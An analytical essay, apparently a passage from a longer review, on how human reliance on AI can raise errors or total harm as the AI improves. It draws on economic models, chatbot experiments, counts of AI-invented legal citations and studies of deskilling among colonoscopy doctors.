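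They tested two remedies on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose to accept the answer or solve the problem themselves. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if they had chosen to solve the problem themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence if they had chosen to solve the problem themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

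| Measure | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI outperforms people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI. People offered the targeted bonus accepted the AI's answer for 10% of the photographs that carried a bonus and 45% of those that didn't, so they chose where to make an effort. Unlike the lapses of attention in the monitoring experiments, this kind of reliance responds directly to pay.

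The bonus on every photograph also encouraged people to pretend they had solved the photographs themselves. Participants in that group often chose to "solve" a photograph and then entered the AI's answer, which earned them the bonus if it was right. They did this 45% of the time, compared with 32% in the group with the targeted bonus and 17% in the group without a bonus.

The evidence that targeted bonuses improve decisions is weaker. Holstein and colleagues report that the one-point gain in overall accuracy was highly significant, but it is only 0.09 standard deviations, normally far too little to detect with 60 people per group. With groups that size, even the larger gain where people outperform the AI, from 49.9% to 57.3%, could be due to chance. The targeted bonus also made the task more mentally demanding and slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs completed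 gives about 15 correct answers in five minutes with the targeted bonus and 16 without a bonus.

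## Misjudging the AI: overestimated ability and double-counted evidence

Unlike the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's model, most people have only a rough idea of how good their AI is, or of how much information it has that they lack. In two models from 2026, such misjudgments can make errors peak. In one, workers overestimate the AI and review its output too little. In the other, they treat its opinion as independent of their own, although both rest largely on the same evidence.

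### Dividing time among projects

In Qi and Wang's model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among projects. Each project takes time *t*₀ to set up. The AI then attempts it, and the worker spends time *t* reviewing and correcting the result. The AI succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−α*s*), where *s* is the AI's scale, roughly the logarithm of its size or computing power, and α is how much scale helps on that kind of project. Review fixes a failed attempt with probability 1 − exp(−*t*). A project fails only if both the AI and the review fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−α*s* − *t*).

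Longer review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker chooses the review time they expect to produce the most successes. They know the AI's scale, for example from its version or price, but they may misjudge α.

Suppose set-up takes one hour, and an hour of review catches 63% of the AI's errors. The table shows the number of successful projects per 100 hours for three workers. One knows the true value of α, one thinks it is double that, and one thinks it is half that.

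| AI alone succeeds | Accurate belief | Overestimates α | Underestimates α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 18% | 35 | 34 | 35 |
| 29% | 38 | 29 | 38 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| 75% | 75 | 75 | 75 |

When the AI succeeds 29% of the time, the overestimating worker thinks it succeeds 50% of the time and stops reviewing. Output falls to 29 successes, fewer than the worker would have managed without AI. Output then rises as the AI improves further, because the worker has already stopped reviewing and each improvement adds successes.

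Qi and Wang prove that this pattern is general. If workers judge the AI's ability accurately, output never falls as the AI's scale increases. If they overestimate it enough, output falls over some range of scales and drops below what they would produce unaided. If they underestimate it, output keeps rising, but more slowly than it could. In the example, output falls over some range once the worker overestimates α by about 40%, and drops below the unaided level once the worker overestimates it by about 80%.

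The firm in the model pays each time a worker uses the AI, so it prefers fewer projects with more careful review. Where overestimation makes output fall, profit falls even faster because the firm also pays for more AI use. Mild underestimation can raise profit by making workers more careful, and in some of Qi and Wang's numerical examples, correcting the underestimation lowers the firm's profit. Charging workers part of the AI's cost also makes them review more, but they stop using the AI if the charge is too high.

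### Errors per project with accurate beliefs

Rising output does not mean that a smaller share of projects fails. Qi and Wang's equation (5) gives the best review time for a worker with accurate beliefs:

*t* + *t*₀ + 1 = exp(α*s* + *t*)

A project fails with probability exp(−α*s* − *t*), which by this equation equals 1/(*t* + *t*₀ + 1). A better AI leads the worker to review less, so the failure rate rises until the worker stops reviewing. Qi and Wang focus on total output, but the failure rates can be calculated from the equation. With a set-up time of 1, the failure rate is about 32% without AI, 37% when the AI alone succeeds 26% of the time (α*s* = 0.3), and 50% when the AI alone succeeds half the time. At that point the worker stops reviewing, so the failure rate depends only on the AI and falls as the AI improves.

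The worker accepts more failures because a better AI makes the worker's time more valuable. An extra minute of review is worthwhile only if it adds more successes than a minute spent on new projects would. Without AI, the worker gets 0.32 successes per hour and does best to stop reviewing each project when its chance of failure falls to 32%. With an AI that succeeds 26% of the time, the worker gets 0.37 successes per hour, so the stopping point rises to 37%. In Lijo's model, by contrast, the reviewer's time has a fixed value, and the final error rate stays constant as long as checking is worthwhile.

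Misjudging α changes the size of the peak and can remove it. The table gives the failure rates of the same three workers.

| AI alone succeeds | Accurate belief | Overestimates α | Underestimates α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 26% | 37% | 62% | 29% |
| 29% | 38% | 71% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 27% |
| 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The sceptical worker's failure rate falls throughout, but the worker produces less. In this example, errors do not peak for anyone who estimates α at half its true value or less.

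All these failure rates are high because a worker whose project fails loses only the time spent on it. The model can also include a penalty for each failure. If the penalty is nine times the reward for a success, the failure rate is much lower but still has a peak.

| AI alone succeeds | Failure rate with a penalty |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 3.2% |
| 95% | 5.0% |
| 99% | 1.0% |

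The worker now keeps reviewing until the AI is 95% accurate, and by then the failure rate has tripled. Higher stakes therefore move the peak towards the accuracies in stories like Arbital's, as they do in Dell'Acqua's model.

This result depends on review being able to catch almost any error, given enough time. With errors that no review can reveal, such as a precedent missing from a legal draft, the failure rate could rise less as the AI improved. The peak also depends on the worker being free to spend the saved time on more projects. Someone with a fixed number of cases and hours can't produce more by reviewing less.

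### Counting the same evidence twice

Economists use the term correlation neglect for the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent. For example, if two friends who have read the same review recommend a restaurant, someone who treats their advice as two separate opinions counts that review twice. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, studied how this mistake affects people who combine an AI's opinion with their own.

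In the model, a person and an AI each have some clues about a yes-or-no question. All clues are equally informative, but any of them may point to the wrong answer. The **overlap**, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person adds up their own evidence, then adds the AI's evidence multiplied by a weight, β, which is 1 when they give the AI's evidence its full weight. A person who neglects correlation does not adjust for the overlap.

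Kong and colleagues call the total strength of someone's evidence their capability. If the person's capability is 1 and the AI's is τ, a person who neglects correlation is right with probability Φ(*r*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

*r* = (1 + βτ) / √(2 + 2β(β + 2λ)τ)

A more capable AI can make this person less accurate if λ is greater than 1 − β/2. At full weight (β = 1), this threshold is an overlap of one half.

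For example, a doctor with 20 clues and a capability of 1, working alone, is right 76.0% of the time. The doctor gives full weight to an AI that shares 80% of its clues with the doctor.

| AI capability | AI's clues | New to the doctor | AI's accuracy alone | Doctor's accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 76.0% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 1 | 63.8% | 75.4% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 69.1% | 75.8% |
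| 0.75 | 15 | 3 | 73.0% | 76.4% |
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 76.0% | 77.2% |

With the five-clue AI, the doctor gains one clue and counts four others twice. If those four are misleading, they have twice the influence they should, and one new clue isn't enough to make up for that. As the AI gains clues, the benefit of the new ones comes to outweigh the harm from double-counting.

When the AI is as capable as the doctor, double-counting makes the doctor overconfident but doesn't reduce accuracy. Correcting for the overlap would mean reducing the weight of both sets of evidence equally, which leads to the same decision.

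In this example, the error rate peaks at a middle level of AI accuracy, but by only 0.6 percentage points. Even if the AI had no clues of its own, a doctor who gave it full weight would lose at most about 1.3 points. The peak also always occurs where the AI is less capable than the person, as it does in the basic advice formula when reliance never falls.

Giving the AI less weight makes a peak less likely. With β = 0.5, a more capable AI can reduce accuracy only if the overlap exceeds 75%. This distrust helps because it partly makes up for counting evidence twice, but it reduces accuracy when the AI is strong and has a lot to add.

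A larger AI's information doesn't necessarily overlap less with what its users know. If an AI gains clues at random from all the clues about a subject, the expected share of its clues that a user already has stays equal to the share of the subject that the user knows. Kong and colleagues therefore suggest training AIs specifically on what people tend to miss, which could make decisions more accurate even if the AI got no better.

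### How people used a strong and a weak chatbot

Kong and colleagues estimated the weight and the overlap from ChatBench, a study by Chang and colleagues in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker worked with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both released in 2024. The estimates cover 2,199 pairs of answers by 315 workers who answered alone first and then received a definite recommendation from the AI.

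AI assistance raised the workers' accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%, yet they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight a rational person would have (β = 0.285).

The study also compares two levels of AI accuracy. The first two rows of the table are Kong and colleagues' results, and the last two are calculated from their counts of cases where only the AI or only the final answer was right.

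| Measure | Llama-3.1-8b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone was right | 78.7% | 88.4% |
| Final answer was right | 79.5% | 85.1% |
| Final answer was wrong when the AI was wrong | 67% | 62% |
| Final answer was wrong when the AI was right | 8% | 9% |

Workers with the stronger AI were no more likely to end up with a wrong answer when it erred. Their final error rate fell from 20.5% to 14.9%, mainly because the AI made fewer errors. Kong and colleagues found no sign that people behaved differently with the two AIs, and they attribute about 93% of the difference in gains to how often the AIs and the workers were right. That estimate has a wide range, from 68% to 148%, but even at the lower end, accuracy would explain most of the difference.

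Complacency could not have made GPT-4o the worse choice, because if workers had accepted all its recommendations, their error rate would have been 11.6%, lower than they achieved with either AI. When their first answer differed from GPT-4o's, they accepted GPT-4o's answer only 70% of the time. A simulated rule chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and GPT-4o's record on that question. It chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. For Llama-3.1-8b, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because they could read the AI's reasoning, which the rule didn't use.

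The estimate of a quarter describes how strongly workers' answers responded to differences in the AI's reliability between questions, not how often they followed the AI. Kong and colleagues measured this reliability by asking the AI each question up to 50 times, which the workers could not do, so some of the apparent distrust may reflect workers not knowing which questions the AI was good at. The estimate also depends on how much certainty the analysis assigns when the AI was right every time or wrong every time, as it was for about 62% of the answers. Different choices gave estimates between 0.22 and 0.37.

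### Whether real users are in range of a peak

ChatBench's users were far from the range in which double-counting would produce a peak. With β = 0.285, a peak would require an overlap above about 0.86. Using their preferred method, Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8b. A second method gave 0.48 and 0.37, which reverses the order of the two AIs, but both estimates are still well below 0.86. The data also contradicted the assumption that people ignore overlap completely. Both AIs were more accurate than the average worker, whereas the peak in this model requires an AI that is less accurate than the person.

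Double-counting is more likely to harm experts who use a mediocre AI. A specialist who learned from the same textbooks as the AI might share most of its evidence and trust it fully. In ChatBench, the overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 0.20, and close to zero in moral reasoning. Even among such experts, the predicted loss is so small that it would be hard to detect in most experiments. Double-counting is therefore a poor explanation for a large peak in errors, though it can explain why a weak AI fails to help someone.

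Overestimating the AI could do much more damage, and there is plenty of evidence that people do it. Qi and Wang mention the American lawyer who filed AI-fabricated citations in federal court. In the lie-detection experiment in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, people overestimated the two weaker AIs. But neither example shows that people would have done worse with a better AI than with a bad one.

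Whether errors peak depends on how fast people's opinion of the AI rises as it improves, rather than on whether that opinion is too high. Someone who believes every AI succeeds 40% of the time will spend equally long reviewing each one, so their failure rate falls whenever the AI gets better, even if they greatly overestimate a bad AI. But Qi and Wang's worker overestimates α by a constant factor, so their opinion of the AI rises too quickly as its scale increases. In the lie-detection experiment, the overestimation disappeared with the best AI, so people's opinions rose more slowly than the AI's accuracy, which makes a peak less likely.

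People also underestimate good systems. In Qi and Wang's terms, the students with the best alarm in the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues put α at about three-quarters of its true value. If the worker in the example with one hour of set-up underestimated α by that much, the failure rate would still peak, but at about 39% instead of 50%.

It is harder to tell whether people with roughly accurate beliefs about an AI respond to a better one by doing more work with less care. Qi and Wang model this but don't test it experimentally. Dell'Acqua's recruiters all reviewed the same 44 applications, so they couldn't take on more. An experiment could test this by paying people for each successful project, letting them choose how many to attempt in a fixed time, and randomly assigning them AIs of at least three levels of accuracy. Without such an experiment, this behavior seems most plausible in jobs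 that reward volume, such as processing claims or writing routine code, and less plausible where everyone has the same caseload.

### Why misjudgment can last

Qi and Wang give several reasons to doubt that people learn how good an AI is by using it. An AI may be good at one task and poor at another, so users learn little about the second from experience with the first. New versions often appear within months, before users have learned much about the old one. And some people think their own case is too unusual for an AI to judge, and its success in other cases doesn't change that belief.

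People can overestimate how much an AI helps them even after using it. Qi and Wang cite an experiment in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to speed them up by more than 20%. The tools made them 19% slower, yet the developers still believed afterwards that they had saved time.

Feedback may also be missing in the cases that would correct a false impression. A doctor can find out whether a patient has cancer by ordering a biopsy, but may never know without one. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models someone who supervises a machine and learns whether it was right only if they decide to act. Following the machine's advice therefore doesn't always provide feedback, because the advice may be to do nothing.

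For example, suppose a hospital has bought one of two machines, and the doctor doesn't know which. The better one detects 90% of cancers and falsely flags 10% of healthy patients. The worse one detects 70% and falsely flags 20%. The hospital has bought the better machine, and 5% of its patients have cancer. If the doctor orders a biopsy whenever the machine recommends one, then out of 1,000 patients, the doctor will order biopsies for 45 with cancer and 95 without it.

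The good machine is only slightly more likely than the bad one to raise a correct alarm, while the bad one is twice as likely to raise a false alarm, so the doctor's confidence in the machine falls. The bad machine would have raised 190 false alarms instead of 95, but the doctor learns only from verified cases and doesn't count the alarms the machine didn't raise as evidence in its favor.

Once confidence is low enough, the doctor relies on their own judgment about whom to biopsy. They now biopsy some patients the machine had classified as healthy, so they check both its positive and negative verdicts, and their confidence recovers. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when the condition is rare enough, this cycle never ends, so the doctor never settles on whether to trust the machine and keeps overruling it even though it is better than they are. ESMT Berlin (2023) pointed out when announcing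 the research that people who keep overruling a good algorithm don't necessarily have an inherent mistrust of it.

When the condition is common, the doctor can make the opposite mistake and may become permanently convinced that the worse machine is the better one. If 60% of patients have the disease and the doctor follows the worse machine, it raises 420 correct alarms and 80 false ones per 1,000 patients. It also misses 180 sick patients, but the doctor never finds out about them. A doctor who gives extra weight to the machine's visible mistakes is less likely to make this error, but one who gives them enough extra weight will permanently reject even the better machine.

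People who never stop doubting a good system keep checking it, and this raises errors mainly by leading them to reject correct advice. Misplaced confidence adds errors when the system is poor, but errors would peak at middling accuracy only if that confidence grew sharply as the system improved. The model explains why misjudgment can last, but it doesn't predict a dangerous middle range, because it compares a good system with a bad one and doesn't cover one system as it improves.

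The learning problem disappears if the person sees the outcome of every case, or draws the correct inference from cases without a known outcome. Few hospitals could biopsy every patient, but a hospital could follow up a random sample of the patients the machine classified as healthy. The doctor could then estimate how many cancers the machine misses, which is impossible using only the biopsies it recommends.

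## Fewer errors per decision, more harm in total

A better AI can lower the final error rate at every step and still do more harm in total, because people may use it more often or for more important decisions. Total harm is the product of three factors:

total harm = number of uses × final error rate × average cost of an error

Suppose a firm's staff use an AI to write 1,000 letters a month. If 4% go out with an error and each error costs $50 to fix, the harm is $2,000 a month. A new version halves the error rate to 2%, and the staff start using it for 3,000 letters a month. They now send out 60 errors instead of 40, and the harm rises to $3,000. If they also use it for more important letters, so that the average error costs $100, the harm rises to $6,000.

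Total harm can therefore peak at a middle level of accuracy even if nobody becomes complacent. Use may grow quickly as an AI becomes good enough to be worth using, partly because workers take on more projects, as in Qi and Wang's model. Once people use it for nearly everything they can, use grows more slowly and each further improvement reduces total harm.

### Invented court citations

Court filings that cite cases made up by an AI show how growth in AI use can outweigh improvements in accuracy. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, began collecting court decisions about such filings in April 2025, and his database kept growing as AI models improved. It went from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) listed 1,455 by May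 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 by November.

Better record-keeping explains some of the growth, but probably not most of it. About 90% of the 712 decisions in Charlotin's database at the end of 2025 dated from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If Charlotin had only become better at finding cases, the database should also have included many from 2023 and 2024. Judges and opposing lawyers may also have started checking citations more often.

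*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that a detector found AI-generated text in 1% of sampled US federal complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. With 18 times as many AI-assisted complaints, the number containing invented citations would rise ninefold even if the share containing them halved.

The trend then seems to have turned. Robert gives Charlotin's counts for 2026 as 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth quarter up to late November. Charlotin credits the fall mainly to better models and tools, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. The formula predicts a rise followed by a fall if use at first grows faster than the error rate shrinks, and later grows more slowly.

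But late reporting may explain part of the fall. The four quarterly counts add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 230 of those earlier cases afterwards. The drop from the first quarter to the third is only 86 cases, so late additions could shrink or even reverse it.

A count like this can't show how often AI-assisted filings go wrong, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints its researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, but also that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. If courts found ten invented citations in 1,000 complaints, that would be one for every 10 complaints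 counted as AI-assisted at the setting that flagged the fewest, and one for every 98 at the setting that flagged the most.

The database also covers only the errors that courts noticed and discussed. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, treat misrepresenting a real case as equivalent to citing made-up law, but finding a misrepresentation requires reading the case. Invented citations could become rarer while subtler errors became more common. A British tracker, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), includes too much, because it counts suspected and disputed cases. Lee had expected better technology to solve the problem of hallucinations, but the tracker grew from two or three known cases in February 2025 to 100 in October 2026. Lee warns that it doesn't establish how error rates compare between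 lawyers and people without a lawyer.

Scientific papers allow a more systematic count, because researchers can check every reference instead of waiting for a judge to notice an invented one. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were invented. That is about 0.13% of all the references audited, and the share for 2025 alone must be higher because the audit also covers earlier years. These shares are of all references, not just AI-written ones, so they would rise if enough additional researchers used AI, even if the AI made fewer mistakes.

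### More consequential tasks

If people trust a more accurate AI with more important work, its average error does more harm. Its overall error rate can also rise, because important tasks are often harder. Suppose an AI makes mistakes in 4% of emails and 20% of contracts, and a firm uses it only for 1,000 emails. A new version halves both error rates, and the firm starts using it for 500 contracts as well. The AI now makes mistakes in 20 emails and 50 contracts, so its overall error rate has risen from 4% to 4.7%.

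Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that people use AI for consequential tasks, but not that they do so because it has improved. Axios reports that health care is quickly adopting AI tools that write clinical notes, despite concerns that they can omit, misstate or fabricate details. An error in a patient's record can matter more than one in an email. But hospitals may be adopting these tools because they save doctors time, and might have bought them even if they were no more accurate than last year.

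The court data suggest the same thing, with similar limits. Shah and Levy note that federal cases are often high-stakes. Lawsuits between residents of different states, for example, must generally involve more than $75,000. The share of federal civil cases with a self-represented party rose from a long-term average of about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where people mainly have to set out the facts in a standard form. Shah and Levy found almost no increase in patent or securities fraud cases, which demand sustained expertise. People seem to use AI where the documents are simple, even if their home is at stake, but Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI caused the increase.

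The average harm per error can also fall if reviewers concentrate on the most serious mistakes. None of these sources measured harm per error over time, so this is the least certain of the three factors.

### Loss of skill

People who use an AI for months or years may get worse at doing the task themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. Once it was introduced, the AI was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

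Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without the AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). These doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so even long practice may not prevent a loss of skill.

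However, Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed too. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The association with AI exposure remained clear after adjusting for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation and other time trends as possible explanations. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Venet Osmani, who also saw several reasons not to blame AI alone.

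The doctors' workload may be one such reason. The study includes 795 colonoscopies from before the AI was introduced and 1,382 from after, 734 of them with AI, even though it leaves out the first 100 at each centre after the introduction. Busier doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they had ever used AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after.

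A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
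|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate changed significantly from the first phase to the last. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, also calls the study's result a reassuring signal.

The Norwegian result weakens the case for a large loss without ruling out a smaller one. The estimated odds ratio, where 1 means no change, was 0.69 in the Polish study (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 for experienced Norwegian doctors (0.76 to 1.12). The intervals overlap, so a moderate loss would fit both studies. The AI also didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors, who may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced ones were still learning, which could have hidden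 a loss. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, while the Polish study counted adenomas of any size.

### What short experiments miss

Most experiments on reliance last an hour or two, so they measure people's error rate before their skill can change. Suppose a loan officer who is right 80% of the time alone starts using an AI that is 85% accurate and follows it in 60% of cases. Each year, the AI's accuracy rises by two points and the officer's accuracy without it falls by four. The table uses the basic advice formula.

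| Years with AI | AI accuracy | Officer's accuracy alone | Final error with AI | Error if the AI is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 80% | 17.0% | 20% |
| 1 | 87% | 76% | 17.4% | 24% |
| 2 | 89% | 72% | 17.8% | 28% |
| 3 | 91% | 68% | 18.2% | 32% |

Final error rises every year, although the AI keeps improving and the officer's reliance stays the same. If the officer's skill then stopped falling at 68% and the AI kept improving, error would fall to 17.0% in the fourth year and 15.8% in the fifth, so it would peak when the AI was 91% accurate.

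An experiment on the first day would miss this. If it tested every version of the AI on officers who were still right 80% of the time, final error would fall from 17.0% with the oldest version to 13.4% with the third-year version, but the officer's actual error rate with the third-year version is 18.2%.

An experiment in the third year could be even more misleading. Officers would make errors in 32% of cases without the AI and 18.2% with it, so researchers might conclude that the AI prevented almost 14 errors per 100 decisions. Compared with officers who had never used AI and were still wrong in 20% of cases, it would prevent fewer than two. The AI would look more useful because officers had become worse at working without it.

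The assumed loss of four points a year is only an illustration, and the real figure is hard to measure, as colonoscopy shows. The advice formula also implies that the loss would matter less if the officer followed the AI more often.

### Compared with decisions made without AI

Greater use also brings more correct decisions, so having more AI errors doesn't by itself mean that people are worse off. The right comparison is with what they would have done without the AI. In the letter example, the staff used the new version for 2,000 more letters than the old one. Whether the total number of errors rose depends on what would otherwise have happened to those letters.

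| The extra 2,000 letters without the new AI | Total errors before | Total errors with the new AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff write them alone and get 5% wrong | 140 | 60 |
| A specialist writes them and gets 0.5% wrong | 50 | 60 |
| Nobody writes them | 40 | 60 |

In the first case, the number of faulty letters falls by more than half, even though the number written with AI rises from 40 to 60. In the second, the AI replaces someone better. In the third, there are 20 more faulty letters but 1,980 more correct ones. If each error costs $50, the change is worthwhile if each extra correct letter is worth more than about 51 cents. The people who pay for the errors may not be the people who benefit, and the calculation doesn't account for this.

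Many people who file invented citations have no lawyer, so AI isn't replacing one. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison (2025), notes that people representing themselves account for most of the US cases in Charlotin's database, and that most Americans can't afford a lawyer. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects to treating these people as a burden on courts when AI is the only help they can afford. It also disputes how much of the rise in self-representation is due to AI. *The New Pro Se*, an analysis of about 2.8 million federal filings, found that the rise persisted after adjusting for earlier trends, but this doesn't prove that AI caused it.

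It is less clear that these people end up better off. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that they filed about 23,000 federal lawsuits a year between 2005 and 2022 and have since filed more than 27,000 in a year. Joshua Levy told MLex that they still very rarely win. An extra lawsuit that fails costs the person a $405 filing fee and takes up the court's time, but some of the extra lawsuits may lead to settlements the person would not otherwise have received.

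Human work without AI can also be worse than people assume. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* describes an audit of 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled against someone who did not respond. A major defect should have prevented the judgment in 4% of the cases, and the judgment should have been smaller in 10%. AI assistance cut reviewers' errors by up to 62% on the tasks that required the most searching through documents, so a court that rejected such a tool because it sometimes errs would be left with its existing errors.

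In colonoscopy, the comparison depends on how much the AI helps while it is on. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. A Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, found a larger gain, from 46.6% to 59.1%. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, which covered 17,604 routine procedures, found a much smaller gain, from 27.3% to 29.5%, and no improvement for advanced adenomas.

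Suppose the whole drop in the Polish study was a loss of skill, so that doctors working without AI now find adenomas in 22.4% of patients instead of 28.4%. If AI adds 8.1 percentage points, they find adenomas in 30.5% of patients when they use it, but it must be on in about three-quarters of procedures for patients as a group to benefit. If it adds only 2.2 points, as in routine practice, doctors find adenomas in 24.6% of patients even with AI, and patients would have been better off if the hospital had never introduced it. A trial that compares the same doctors with and without AI can't detect this harm, because both groups of patients see doctors who have already lost some skill. Detecting it would require a comparison group of doctors who don't use AI at all, and such doctors will be harder to find as its use spreads.
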